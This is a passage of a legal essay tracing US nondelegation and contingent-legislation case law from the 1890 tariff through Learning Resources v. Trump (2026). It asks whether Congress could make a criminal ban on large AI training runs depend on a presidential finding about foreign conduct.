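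The duties sharply reduced trade. In May 1892, Hurtado warned in *Señor Hurtado to Mr. Blaine* that commerce between the two countries would soon be ruined. He had an interest in saying so, but Ford's figures support his warning. American imports of coffee from Colombia, Venezuela and Haiti fell from 73 million pounds in 1892 to about 22 million in 1893. Coffee sold in New York for 13 to 16 cents a pound, so a three-cent duty was roughly a fifth of the price, and buyers turned to Brazil and other countries whose coffee still entered free.

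Ford detested the policy but saw a practical limit on it. The three countries had supplied less than an eighth of American coffee. He calculated that Americans would have paid $18 million in duties on their coffee if all the growers in Central and South America had refused to bargain. Harrison could penalize Colombia without imposing duties on that scale because Brazil had reached an agreement.

Meardon counts at least nine cases in which section 3 produced concessions. Colombia made none and waited for the election of 1892, which the Democrats won after denouncing the policy as "sham reciprocity." Grover Cleveland's new administration pressed for a new tariff but did not publicly accept that Colombia had been right. In 1894 Congress repealed section 3, which restored equal treatment for Colombian coffee, so no one in Washington had to withdraw the finding.

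## How much discretion may Congress leave to the official today?

Harlan upheld the McKinley Tariff by treating the President's judgment about foreign duties as a finding of fact. Congress soon gave officials decisions that were harder to describe as fact-finding. The Supreme Court's *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* (1935) lists several such laws that the Court upheld in the two decades after *Field*. The Treasury Secretary set purity standards for imported tea, the Secretary of War decided which bridges unreasonably obstructed shipping, and the Secretary of Agriculture required permits to graze sheep in forest reserves. In these laws, Congress stated an aim and left an official to work out what it required, without naming a trigger. The test that courts now apply to both kinds of statute comes from another tariff case.

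### From a named event to an intelligible principle

In 1922, Congress wanted import duties to cancel out any cost advantage foreign producers had. It doubted that its figures were accurate, and it knew that costs would change. Section 315 of the Tariff Act of 1922 therefore provided that if an investigation showed that a duty did not equalize the costs of production in the United States and in the main competing country, the President "shall" proclaim the change needed to equalize them. The new rate took effect thirty days after the proclamation.

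Congress limited this power in several ways. The President could not raise or lower a rate by more than half, or move goods on or off the duty-free list. The Tariff Commission first had to investigate and hold a hearing after public notice. In comparing costs, the President had to consider wages, materials, wholesale prices and any help foreign producers got from their governments, as far as he found it practicable. If the difference in costs later changed or disappeared, he had to change the rate again. But section 315 did not require him to start an investigation.

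President Coolidge used the power in May 1924 to raise the duty on barium dioxide, a chemical that came mainly from Germany, from four cents a pound to six. That was the largest increase the Act allowed. He described it as the amount needed to equalize costs "within the limit" that Congress had set, so the proclamation doesn't show whether the German cost advantage was exactly two cents or larger. An importer challenged the extra two cents, arguing that Congress had given the President its power to tax.

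Writing for a unanimous Supreme Court in *J. W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), Chief Justice William Howard Taft rejected the argument. The difference in costs might be hard to calculate, he wrote, but what Congress wanted was "perfectly clear and perfectly intelligible." Railroad rates were far too numerous for Congress to fix one by one, so it had told a commission to set rates that were just and reasonable. Taft saw no reason why Congress could not treat customs duties similarly. He concluded that Congress does not delegate legislative power as long as it lays down "an intelligible principle" that the official must follow.

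*Field* supports this conclusion less well than Taft suggested. He said that *Field* "amply sustained" it, since the President in that case had not even had a commission to advise him. But Congress wrote every rate itself in 1890, whereas in 1922 it let the President set the rate. An importer reading the 1922 Act could tell that the duty on barium dioxide would be between two and six cents, but not the exact rate. In other respects, the 1922 Act was easier to uphold. Comparing production costs is closer to arithmetic than deciding whether a tariff is "unreasonable," and under section 315 the length of a change depended on costs rather than on what the President thought just.

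Taft's opinion for the Supreme Court also allowed contingent legislation. Taft wrote that if Congress cannot decide when a rule should take effect, because that depends on "future conditions," it may leave the timing to an executive or to the voters of a district. A lawyer defending a statute with a trigger can still argue that Congress made the rule and left only its timing open. Since 1928, however, lawyers have rarely needed this argument, because a well-defined trigger is also an intelligible principle.

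### When Congress requires no finding

A ban on shipping oil failed even under the new test. During the Depression, Texas and other states limited how much oil each producer could pump, and some producers pumped more. The industry called the excess "hot oil." Section 9(c) of the National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933 authorized the President to ban shipments of hot oil across state lines or abroad. Anyone who broke the ban faced a fine of up to $1,000, six months in prison, or both. President Roosevelt imposed the ban 25 days after the Act became law, in a single sentence that cited the statute and gave no reasons.

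Two groups of Texas oil companies sued, and in January 1935 eight justices ruled for them. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes looked in the statute for a policy on shipping hot oil, a standard for the President's decision, and a requirement that the President make a finding before acting, and found none of them. Section 9(c) set no conditions for imposing the ban, so the President could impose it or not, for any reason.

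Hughes's ruling matters for any ban that refers to another government's conduct, because section 9(c) did so too. It covered only oil that exceeded a state's limit, so if Texas raised its limit, the ban covered less oil. Hughes answered that the reference to state limits merely defined the subject of a ban that the President was free to "enact, or not to enact, as he pleases." Suppose Congress authorized the President to ban the training of any AI model larger than China permits. China's rules would determine which models the ban covered, but the President could still choose not to impose it. On Hughes's reasoning, the reference to China would not make that statute contingent legislation.

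The government argued that the Act's opening section guided the President by listing aims that included ending unfair competition, conserving natural resources and making the fullest use of industry's capacity. Hughes replied that the President could not tell from the list whether to ban hot oil. Justice Benjamin Cardozo, the only dissenter, thought the list was enough. He reasoned that Congress had chosen the product and the remedy, leaving the President some choice about when to act but "none whatever as to the means." He also thought that hot oil plainly conflicted with the listed aims, since it wasted the oil fields and forced law-abiding dealers to compete with lawbreakers.

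Cardozo was persuasive about what Congress probably wanted, because it is hard to see why Congress would single out hot oil if it didn't object to it. But the Act's aims conflicted. It also set out to remove obstructions to interstate commerce, and a ban on shipping oil is an obstruction. Cardozo answered that a temporary restriction might expand trade in the long run. A President could have used the Act's list of aims to justify imposing the ban, lifting it or never starting it.

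Hughes separately objected that Roosevelt's order contained no finding. Even if the opening section could be read to set conditions, he wrote, the President would have had to state that they were met. Before the government punishes someone for violating an official's order, due process requires it to show that the official had authority to issue the order. If that authority depends on facts, "those determinations must be shown." The government's lawyers had argued that Roosevelt's decision to act implied a finding, and that reciting one about the public interest would be a formality. Their argument was probably correct but damaging, since a finding can only be a formality if the statute gives the President nothing definite to find.

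Another part of the case showed how easily people could lose track of rules the President made by order. One group of companies had also challenged production quotas in a code for the oil industry, and the trial judge had forbidden officials to enforce them. An executive order had deleted the relevant paragraph before the companies sued, but the companies, the prosecutors and the judges had all missed the deletion. Congress passed the Federal Register Act that July.

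A required finding helps a statute survive only if it limits what the official can do next. In May 1935, the Court struck down the Act's central provision in *Schechter Poultry*. The provision let the President approve "codes of fair competition" that trade groups had written for their industries. Unlike section 9(c), it required findings. The President had to determine, for example, that the group was representative and that its code was not designed to promote monopoly. But those findings left open what a code should contain, and codes regulated wages, hours and selling practices across whole industries. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court described the President's authority under the provision as "virtually unfettered."

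### A condition on a domestic rule

Four years later, in the Supreme Court's *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), Hughes upheld a trigger for a rule about ordinary domestic business. Tobacco auctioneers sold about one basket every ten seconds, in a technical vocabulary only insiders understood. The buyers were experts in grading tobacco, and most growers were not. The Tobacco Inspection Act of 1935 let the Secretary of Agriculture designate an auction market, after which nobody could offer tobacco for sale there until a federal inspector had graded it. Violators faced a fine of up to $1,000, a year in prison, or both. The Secretary could designate a market only if two-thirds of the growers who voted approved.

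For the market at Oxford, North Carolina, the government sent out more than 8,600 ballots. Growers returned 1,896, and 1,782 of those were in favor, which was 94 percent of the votes but only about a fifth of the ballots sent out. Warehouse owners and auctioneers had to follow the rule but had no vote, and a group of them sued.

Hughes, who had written both 1935 opinions, held that the vote gave growers no legislative power. Congress had written the inspection rule and had "merely placed a restriction upon its own regulation" by withholding it from each market until the growers approved. He quoted Taft's passage on local votes, which cited *Locke's Appeal*, the Pennsylvania liquor case. The Court thereby accepted for federal law that a vote can be a proper condition for a law to take effect, a view the New York judges had rejected in *Barto v. Himrod*. Two justices dissented without giving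 reasons.

The warehouse owners also complained that the rule covered them but not their competitors. The Secretary had designated only three of North Carolina's forty markets because he had too few inspectors. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because Congress may regulate some places before others and learn from the results. The statute had also told the Secretary to begin where inspectors could serve the most growers.

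*Currin* is useful to anyone defending a domestic ban with a trigger, because the rule carried criminal penalties and the Court did not rely on the President's role in foreign affairs. Much of the tobacco was bound for export, but Hughes treated sales to other states the same way. The burden was light, though, since an inspector looked at the tobacco about an hour before the auction and the grower could then sell it. The trigger was also closely related to the rule's purpose, which was to protect the people voting on it. If Congress makes a domestic ban depend on a foreign government's conduct, it needs to explain what that conduct has to do with the ban.

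### When a lapse clause cancels a statute

A lapse clause, unlike a start clause, is open to the objection that a President who ends a ban Congress enacted is repealing a law without Congress. The Court accepted a similar argument against the Line Item Veto Act of 1996, which let the President cancel certain spending items and tax breaks in a bill within five days of signing it.

President Clinton canceled at least 82 items. One had protected New York from repaying Medicaid money, which the state put at up to $2.6 billion. Another was a tax break to help farmers' cooperatives buy processing plants. A cooperative of about thirty Idaho potato growers was negotiating for a plant when Clinton canceled the tax break. The Court ruled against the Act by six to three (FindLaw, 2024). The majority relied on the procedure in Article I for making laws, which also applies to repealing them. It did not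 decide whether Congress had delegated too much, so giving the President better guidance might not have saved the Act.

In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the government cited *Field* to defend the president's line-item veto cancellations. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the Supreme Court, rejected the comparison because the 1890 tariff differed from the line-item veto in three ways. Each difference bears on how Congress should draft a lapse clause.

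One difference was timing. Stevens wrote that the President's power under the 1890 tariff depended on a condition that did not exist when Congress passed the tariff, whereas a President who canceled an item within five days was acting on facts that Congress had just considered. His history is doubtful, because many governments already taxed American goods in 1890, but the distinction matters for drafting. Suppose Congress bans large training runs when everyone knows that a foreign laboratory is conducting one. A President who suspends the ban a week later because of that laboratory is overruling Congress. The drafter can avoid this by requiring a change after the date of the Act, such as a country starting or resuming such runs.

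Stevens also relied on the President's duty to act. Under the 1890 tariff, the President had to suspend free entry once he had made the finding. Stevens took this duty from Harlan's opinion in *Field* and did not mention that Harrison had delayed his proclamations while he bargained. The Line Item Veto Act also required findings, including that a cancellation would reduce the deficit and would not harm the national interest, but a President who made them could still decline to cancel the item. This difference favors a lapse clause under which the President "shall" suspend the ban, but the word "may" would not necessarily make the clause invalid. The older laws that Stevens distinguished from the veto included the cattle law of 1866, which permitted the President to lift an import ban once it was safe to do so.

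The remaining difference was that a President who suspended free coffee was carrying out Congress's policy, while one who canceled an item was rejecting it. Clinton canceled the tax break for cooperatives partly because it was not aimed at small and medium-sized ones, which was a reasonable criticism of a choice Congress had already made. A lapse clause is therefore safer if the Act explains why the ban should end. If Congress bans training on the understanding that rival countries will stop too, a President who lifts the ban after a rival resumes is carrying out that understanding, but one who lifts it because it is hurting the economy is not. A clause that allows suspension whenever "the national interest" requires it would let the President lift the ban for either reason, and so begins to resemble the line-item veto.

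Congress can even word a contingent law as a repeal. An 1830 shipping law provided that certain duties "shall be repealed" once the President determined that a foreign country had stopped discriminating. Stevens distinguished such laws from the line-item veto because Congress itself had decided on the repeal and left the President only to determine whether the event had occurred. He noted that they all concerned foreign trade, where Presidents have more freedom, but called Congress's own decision the more important point. A footnote gives a domestic example, in which Congress provided that conflicting statutes lose their force when the Supreme Court issues new rules of procedure for lower federal courts.

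### Can a finding hide a policy choice?

Gorsuch's 2019 dissent in *Gundy*, which Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas joined, would have made the general test stricter. Gorsuch argued that later judges had read Taft's phrase much more loosely than Taft intended. In his view, Congress had arguably made all the relevant policy decisions in *Hampton*, though the President may have had to do intricate calculations.

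He proposed returning to three older categories of permitted statute. Congress could decide the policy and let others fill in the details. It could write a rule for private conduct and make its application depend on executive fact-finding, for which he cited *The Brig Aurora*. Or it could give the other branches tasks that were not legislative, including some in foreign affairs that already fell within the President's own powers. A court applying his approach would ask whether the statute identifies the facts the official must consider and the criteria for measuring them and, most importantly, whether Congress made the policy judgments.

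Contingent legislation would thus survive under the stricter test, but only if judges can tell a finding of fact from a policy choice. Cardozo's dissent in *Panama Refining* shows how difficult that can be. He denied that a President choosing among the Recovery Act's many aims was expressing a personal preference. Citing *Field* and *Locke's Appeal*, he wrote that the President was to "study the facts objectively" and see whether a ban would help the economy recover. If that counts as fact-finding, Congress can fit a law into the fact-finding category by making a ban depend on an official's finding that it would be helpful.

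Gorsuch's demand for criteria partly answers this objection. Two officials with the same cost records should arrive at roughly the same duty on barium dioxide. But the calculation still required choosing which German factories to study and which years to use, and Congress had also told the President to consider various other advantages and disadvantages. Gorsuch did not explain how much judgment of this sort turns a finding into a policy, and Wickham Smith could not answer that question in *Field* either. In a 1989 dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia had already concluded that the debate was "not over a point of principle but over a question of degree."

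Only four justices, including Kagan, supported her opinion in *Gundy*. Justice Samuel Alito cast the fifth vote to uphold the statute but said he would support reconsidering the Court's approach if a majority were willing. Justice Brett Kavanaugh had joined the Court too late to take part. Three justices dissented and Alito was open to change, so one more vote might have been enough to replace the test.

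### The test after 2025

That vote did not come in *Consumers' Research*, decided on June 27, 2025. Kagan wrote for six justices, including Kavanaugh and Roberts, though Roberts had joined Gorsuch's dissent six years earlier. Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito dissented.

Telecommunications companies pay a share of their revenue into the phone and internet subsidy fund. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets that share every quarter, and for early 2022 it was 25.2 percent. The statute sets no maximum and requires only that the money be "sufficient" for the subsidy programs. Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, argued that the payments were taxes and that Congress may not let an agency impose taxes without a definite limit, such as a rate or a cap.

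The Supreme Court replied that *Hampton* had rejected a special rule for taxes and that the result there had not depended on the 50 percent cap. Kagan added that a numerical limit can be too high to have any effect. Under the challengers' rule, Congress could let the FCC collect any amount up to $5 trillion, but could not tell it to collect only what it needed. She read "sufficient" as both a minimum and a maximum, just as a friend asked to order enough food for five people should not order 500 boxes of pizza.

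The word would still mean little if the FCC could decide what the money was for. Kagan therefore looked at the rest of the statute. Congress had named the beneficiaries, including rural areas, low-income people, schools and libraries. It had also described the services they should receive, which had to be affordable, widely used and essential to education, health or safety. The Court held that each of these criteria was mandatory, rejecting Consumers' Research's argument that the FCC could disregard some of them. Together the criteria gave the FCC a policy to follow, limited its power, and let courts and the public check whether it had obeyed.

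None of this requires Congress to name an event. A ban with a precise trigger and fixed consequences would leave an official less discretion than the FCC has, so in that respect it should be easier to uphold. But Kagan also repeated that Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power. An agency whose action will "affect the entire national economy" needs clearer instructions than one that settles a narrow technical point. A vague trigger that courts would accept for a duty on one chemical might be too vague for a ban that stops work across a major industry.

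The three main opinions in the case emphasized this idea of proportion and the practice of reading a vague phrase in the context of the whole statute. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, predicts that lower courts will develop both. *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine*, a Cato Institute commentary, argues that none of the Court's precedents would prevent it from striking down a statute in the future.

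Kavanaugh's concurrence suggests why the majority felt little need for a stricter test. In his view, two other developments had already eased many of the concerns about broad delegations. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and under the major questions doctrine they presume that Congress has not let officials issue domestic rules of great political or economic significance unless it clearly says so. Both developments allow a judge to rule against an official without striking down an Act of Congress. Similarly, in the tariff decision of February 2026, the majority held that the emergency statute the President had relied on did not authorize tariffs at all, so it did not have to decide whether Congress could have given him that much discretion.

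## Do looser rules for foreign affairs reach a ban on conduct at home?

In the tariff case, the government argued that courts should read a President's powers generously in foreign affairs. That argument might help defend an AI ban whose foreign trigger is vague. But the leading cases concern imported goods: British merchandise in 1813, sugar and coffee in 1892, and barium dioxide in 1928. A ban on large training runs would have a foreign trigger, but it would restrict what Americans do with their own computers in the United States.

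A court could relax either of two doctrines for foreign affairs without relaxing the other. The nondelegation doctrine limits the powers Congress may give an official. The major questions doctrine requires an official who claims a power of great economic or political consequence to point to clear authorization in a statute.

### The arms embargo of 1934

The closest precedent is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), because it involved a crime committed inside the United States. Bolivia and Paraguay went to war in 1932 (Lofgren, *Curtiss-Wright Export Corporation, United States v. 299 U.S. 304 (1936)*). In May 1934, Congress passed a joint resolution making it a crime to sell arms to either country "in any place in the United States" once the President had made a finding and proclaimed it. Offenders faced a fine of up to $10,000, two years in prison, or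 both. President Roosevelt issued the proclamation the same day. Prosecutors later accused the Curtiss-Wright company and others of conspiring, starting the day after the proclamation, to sell fifteen machine guns to Bolivia.

Roosevelt had to find that a ban "may contribute to the reestablishment of peace." This was a forecast of whether the ban would do any good, and an easy one to make, since almost any arms embargo might contribute to peace. The New York judges in *Barto v. Himrod* thought a legislature had to decide for itself whether a law would do good. Roosevelt also had to consult the other American republics and secure their cooperation, which made sense because Bolivia could otherwise buy its machine guns elsewhere. He proclaimed only that he had been "assured" of the cooperation he considered necessary, so he relied on a promise, as Madison had in 1810. The Supreme Court held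 that findings that repeated the resolution's wording were sufficient.

The company objected that Roosevelt alone decided whether the ban would help, whether to proclaim it, when to end it and what exceptions to allow. As Lofgren notes, the 1935 rulings against New Deal laws had strengthened this argument, and the trial court accepted it. Justice George Sutherland, writing for the Supreme Court, assumed, without deciding, that the resolution would have been invalid as a domestic law. He upheld it because its "whole aim" was to affect a situation outside the United States.

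Sutherland argued partly from history that power over foreign relations passed from the British Crown directly to the colonies as a unit, so the federal government would have had it even if the Constitution had never mentioned it. Even if this shows that the nation has the power, it doesn't show how far Congress may hand its share to the President. He argued more convincingly that the President has diplomats and confidential sources, and may learn something after Congress has voted that makes it unwise to act or to explain the decision. Sutherland concluded that Congress should not have to set "narrowly definite standards" in this field.

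The practical argument suits an AI ban fairly well, because officials would probably learn about a foreign training run from secret intelligence. The 1934 resolution also resembles an agreed halt to AI development, since in both cases the American ban is much more useful if other countries join it. *Curtiss-Wright* shows that the looser rule can cover a sale on American soil that is punishable by prison.

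Even so, the buyers were foreign governments, and the guns were meant for a foreign battlefield. Congress would presumably ban large training runs at least partly because a model trained in Ohio might harm people in Ohio. That aim is not purely external, even if other countries' conduct triggers the ban. The people the Act stopped from working would still be Americans with American customers, even if its preamble were full of references to diplomacy.

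In the tariff case, Gorsuch read *Curtiss-Wright* much more narrowly than Sutherland wrote it. He pointed out that the resolution covered one class of goods and two countries and required both a finding and consultation, so in his view Congress had set the policy. He was willing to read Sutherland's broader language as saying that delegation rules must allow for powers the Constitution gives the President directly, such as negotiating with other governments, but he would "hesitate to read more into the decision than that."

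Gorsuch described the resolution accurately but left out that Roosevelt could make exceptions to the ban, a power he passed to the Secretary of State, and could end the ban whenever he liked. Thomas, by contrast, overstated the ruling. He wrote that the Court had upheld a delegation that would have been invalid for internal affairs, but Sutherland had only assumed it would be invalid. Neither opinion settles whether a similar resolution aimed at conditions at home would be valid.

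### Learning Resources v. Trump

In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 allowed the President to impose tariffs. The Act lets the President declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. The declaration gives the President certain powers over property in which a foreign country or its citizens have an interest, including the power to "regulate" its "importation."

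In the terms used for the Norland Act, this statute has a loose trigger and an open-ended consequence. President Trump declared one emergency over illegal drugs and another over trade deficits. In response to the first, he put tariffs of 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10 percent on most Chinese goods. In response to the second, he put tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners. He changed the rates often. In April 2025, he raised the trade-deficit tariff on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 percent and, a day later, to 125 percent, which brought the total tariff on most of them to 145 percent. The government argued that courts could not review the emergency declarations.

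Seven small businesses and twelve states sued, in two cases, and won by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that a tariff is a tax, and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. Many federal statutes let officials "regulate" something, but the government could not name one where that word included the power to tax. The 1977 Act also lists eight other verbs, such as "block" and "prohibit," none of which refers to raising money. The same clause lets the President "regulate" exports, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government's reading would have made part of the Act unconstitutional.

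Justice Kagan counted ninety-nine possible combinations of the Act's nine verbs and eleven kinds of transaction, of which ninety-eight had nothing to do with raising revenue. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson added that the committee reports on the Act describe a power to freeze and control foreign property.

| Justices | Does the 1977 Act allow tariffs? | Major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | Applies, and the President fails it |
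| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Not needed, because an ordinary reading gives the same answer |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | Satisfied, and in any case does not apply to foreign affairs |

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) points out that only the parts of Roberts's opinion that six justices joined are binding. Those parts concern the difference between regulating and taxing, so they offer little guidance on bans. The majority listed blocking imports among the things Presidents may do under the Act. Kavanaugh thought it absurd that a President could block all Chinese products but not impose even a one-dollar tariff on any of them.

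After losing under a statute with almost no limits, President Trump turned to a narrower one, section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. It permits a surcharge of up to 15 percent for up to 150 days, and it has a definite trigger, a large and serious "balance-of-payments" deficit. The Congressional Research Service doubted that a trade deficit meets that description, noting that the government's own lawyers had told a lower court that the two kinds of deficit were "conceptually distinct."

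### Is there an exception for foreign affairs?

Roberts, joined by Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett, also applied the major questions doctrine. The Court had used it to reject a plan to cancel $430 billion in student loans under a power to "waive or modify" loan rules, and a vaccine mandate for 84 million people under a power to ensure safe workplaces. In each case, an official had claimed a very large power based on fairly general words. Roberts thought the power claimed for the tariffs was even larger. The government had said that trade agreements resting on them could be worth $15 trillion. No President had used the 1977 Act for tariffs in almost fifty years, and the statutes that plainly allowed tariffs usually capped the rate, set a time limit or required an investigation.

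The government replied that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. Roberts accepted that the President has some independent powers in that field and that Congress often means to leave him room to act. But the government had conceded that the President has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime. Roberts saw no reason to expect Congress to give up its tariff power in vague language just because tariffs affect other countries. He limited the point to tariffs, "whatever may be said of other powers that implicate foreign affairs."

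Gorsuch proposed a more general test. He would relax the doctrine where a statute overlaps with a power the President holds under the Constitution, such as commanding the armed forces, but not merely because the President wants to use a statute to influence another government. Otherwise, he warned, Congress could lose control of many of its powers through a few loose words, and a President could veto any attempt to take them back. He also asked whether the Court's earlier cases on power plants and COVID-19 would have been "foreign affairs" cases too, since climate change and pandemics cross borders.

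Kavanaugh, writing for the three dissenters, thought Congress had clearly authorized the tariffs. President Nixon imposed a 10 percent tariff in 1971, and an appeals court upheld it under an earlier statute with the same words, "regulate" and "importation." In 1976, the Supreme Court let President Ford charge fees on imported oil under a power to "adjust the imports." Kavanaugh concluded from these precedents that when Congress passed the 1977 Act, everyone would have understood its words to include tariffs. Roberts answered that one cautious ruling from a specialized appeals court had not settled what the words meant, and that the oil statute was more explicit.

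Kavanaugh argued in the alternative that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs at all. It exists partly to reinforce the nondelegation doctrine, which the Court applies more loosely in foreign affairs. It also rests on a guess about what Congress meant, and in foreign affairs Congress often does intend to give the President wide discretion. He added that tariffs are useful in bargaining. The President had raised tariffs on India in August 2025 over its purchases of Russian oil, and reduced them in February 2026 after India, according to the government, promised to stop buying it.

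Kavanaugh cited two cases in which the Court had allowed major actions under laws worded in general terms. In 2004, it held that a law authorizing military force let the President detain an American who had fought alongside the Taliban, although the law did not mention detention. In 1981, it let President Reagan suspend Americans' lawsuits against Iran as part of the deal that freed the hostages in Tehran. Gorsuch answered that both cases involved powers the President already had, over war and over settling claims with other governments. His argument was stronger, at least on the 1981 case, because the Court there found that the 1977 Act did not authorize the suspension and upheld it partly on other grounds.

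Kavanaugh objected to Gorsuch's test because, he said, judges have never agreed on what counts as an "independent" presidential power, and he called it chaotic to make the doctrine depend on that. Both justices relied on an article by the law professors Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith. Gorsuch quoted its view that the exception to the nondelegation doctrine really concerns independent presidential powers, while Kavanaugh quoted its prediction that the major questions doctrine would have "less purchase" in foreign affairs.

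Kavanaugh also noted that three justices had applied the doctrine to a foreign affairs statute, three would not, and three did not accept the doctrine at all, so he considered the question at least open. His count is right, but it helps a President only to a limited extent, because Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson rejected the tariffs without relying on the doctrine. A President who relies on a vague statute can therefore still lose a foreign affairs case.

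The vote would look different in a domestic case, because Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito have all supported the doctrine in such cases. With Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, that makes six justices. If a President tried to base an AI ban on an old statute with general wording, much could depend on whether the justices classified the ban as domestic. Kavanaugh accepted that foreign policy often has large effects at home. But he called tariffs a foreign matter partly because they "do not apply to goods produced in America," and that reason would not cover a ban on American training runs.

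The doctrine should cause less trouble for a new Act that names the banned conduct and tells the President when the ban begins. The justices who apply the doctrine disagree about how explicit Congress has to be. Gorsuch treats it as a rule that protects Congress, even when the most natural reading of a statute would favor the President. Barrett thinks judges should not reject the most natural reading, and she uses the doctrine only as part of the context for finding that reading. She gave the example of a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun. Most people would not take that as permission for two days at an amusement park and a night in a hotel. Gorsuch replied that this is only because the babysitter is acting for someone else, and that a parent who got the same instruction from the other parent might well take the trip.

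### Thomas, Gorsuch and core legislative power

Thomas also wrote a separate dissent about the Constitution. In his view, the nondelegation doctrine protects only core legislative power, the power to make rules under which people lose life, liberty or property. He would let Congress delegate its other powers, and would not require it to do so clearly.

He based this on the clause that gives legislative power to Congress and on the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, which descends from Magna Carta. He argued that, by the founding, this guarantee meant the government could take away a person's basic rights only under a law made by the legislature. One of his examples is unusually close to a ban on building AI. In 1611, Chief Justice Coke held that King James I could not prohibit new buildings in London by proclamation, because the king could not "create any offence" without Parliament.

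Thomas placed rules for interstate trade, internal taxes and the punishment of counterfeiting on the protected side. His discussion of interstate trade mentioned limits on drug shipments that Congress enforces with fines or prison. He placed the powers to raise armies, borrow money, grant patents and regulate foreign commerce on the other side. Many of these powers had once belonged to the king, and early Congresses had delegated them freely. In 1790, for example, Congress let the President borrow up to $12 million, and in 1791 it let him raise 2,000 troops. Thomas added that importing was a privilege the government could withdraw or charge for.

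Thomas also found support in the Constitutional Convention. James Madison had proposed letting the President exercise powers that Congress delegated, as long as they were "not Legislative nor Judiciary in their nature." The Convention rejected the amendment after other delegates called it unnecessary. Thomas inferred that everyone accepted that some of Congress's powers were not legislative. That is possible, but the delegates' silence is weak evidence of what they believed, because they had little reason to debate an amendment they thought redundant.

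Gorsuch first replied from the text of Article I, which gives Congress "all legislative Powers herein granted" and then lists them in one section, without separating the powers that affect life, liberty and property from the rest. He quoted Hamilton, who called regulating foreign trade a legislative power, and drafts from the Convention that described raising armies and establishing post offices the same way. Thomas answered that people at the time also used "legislative" loosely, for anything a legislature did.

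Gorsuch's evidence from the early Congresses is harder to dismiss. The House refused, on delegation grounds, to let the President choose postal routes, though choosing a postal route deprives nobody of life, liberty or property. According to Gorsuch, when four members objected to the army bill in 1798, nobody replied that the rule against delegation did not apply to armies. The bill's supporters should have said so if Thomas's theory had been common knowledge. Thomas replied that Gorsuch's reading of these debates was hard to reconcile with the many broad delegations that early Congresses passed.

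The Court's precedents favor Gorsuch as well. In *Hampton*, Taft examined whether Congress had given the President enough guidance to set a customs duty, which would have been pointless if tariffs were exempt. Gorsuch also quoted a 2018 dissent in which Thomas wrote that the rule covers more than delegations affecting "life, liberty, or property." Thomas in turn quoted Gorsuch, who had conceded in 2025 that tariffs and domestic taxes might "present different contexts" for delegation.

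Thomas's view explains some early trade laws more easily than Gorsuch's does. Gorsuch's view that Congress usually set the policy itself fits the shipping duties but not the 1794 embargo power or the 1799 law on trade with France. Gorsuch would have to argue that those two overlapped with the President's own powers, or concede that Congress went too far.

### The scholars' dispute

Historians of the founding interpret the same statutes differently. If Mortenson and Bagley are right that there was no nondelegation rule, Congress could let the President decide for any reason when an AI ban begins, and the foreign trigger would not matter constitutionally. Wurman's rule, that Congress must settle the important subjects itself, is harder to apply. A ban on a major line of research is surely important, but Congress could claim to have settled the subject by writing the ban. The starting date might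 be only a detail, depending on how much the President had to decide.

Michael McConnell, a law professor and former federal judge, takes a position between them in *The President Who Would Not Be King* (2020), and Thomas relied on him heavily. McConnell argues that many powers in Article I were royal powers that the framers moved to Congress, and that Congress could delegate those to the President. In his view, Congress could not delegate strictly legislative authority, which he defines as power to make rules "binding on persons or property within the nation."

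Gorsuch also quoted McConnell, who wrote that trade regulation had become a "legislative concern" in Britain by the American Revolution. That history makes it harder to treat foreign commerce as a purely royal power in 1787, but it does not affect McConnell's view of rules that bind people at home.

The founding-era evidence doesn't fit any of these positions neatly. Members of the House had a political reason to keep control of postal routes, since their constituents wanted mail, so the vote may reveal less about constitutional principle than Gorsuch suggests. McConnell's line between internal and external matters could also be drawn in different places. In 1790, Congress let the President write rules for people licensed to trade with Native Americans, and set a penalty of $1,000 for breaking them. Thomas follows McConnell in treating this as external relations, but the President used the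 power to restrict liquor sales by traders who were themselves subject to American law.

### A ban backed by prison

None of the justices discussed a ban on AI, so the following comparison of Thomas and Gorsuch is inferred from their opinions. It covers a ban on large training runs and a ban on exporting advanced chips, both punishable by prison.

| What Congress enacts | Thomas | Gorsuch |
|---|---|---|
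| No large training runs, once the President finds that named countries have stopped theirs | Probably valid, because Congress wrote the rule and the President finds a fact | Probably valid, for the same reason |
| No large training runs, if the President thinks a ban would serve the national interest | Invalid, because this delegates core legislative power | Probably invalid, because the President makes the policy choice |
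| No chip exports, if the President thinks a ban would serve the national interest | Probably valid, because it concerns foreign commerce | Doubtful, unless it overlaps with the President's own powers |

Thomas would strictly protect domestic conduct, even though he was the justice most willing to let the President set tariffs. Clear wording would not save a delegation of core power. A vague foreign trigger would not save it either, because his distinction depends on whom the rule binds and what they stand to lose. A developer facing prison for running computers in Texas is in much the same position as a Londoner forbidden to build a house.

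Thomas's theory is less certain for domestic conduct tied to foreign trade. The defendants in *Curtiss-Wright* also faced prison for something they did in the United States, yet he cites that case with approval. He must therefore think that selling arms to a foreign government counts as foreign commerce wherever the sale takes place. A prosecutor could try to make a similar argument about a training run if the developer planned to sell the model abroad. That argument would be a weak defense of a general ban, which would also cover models meant only for American users.

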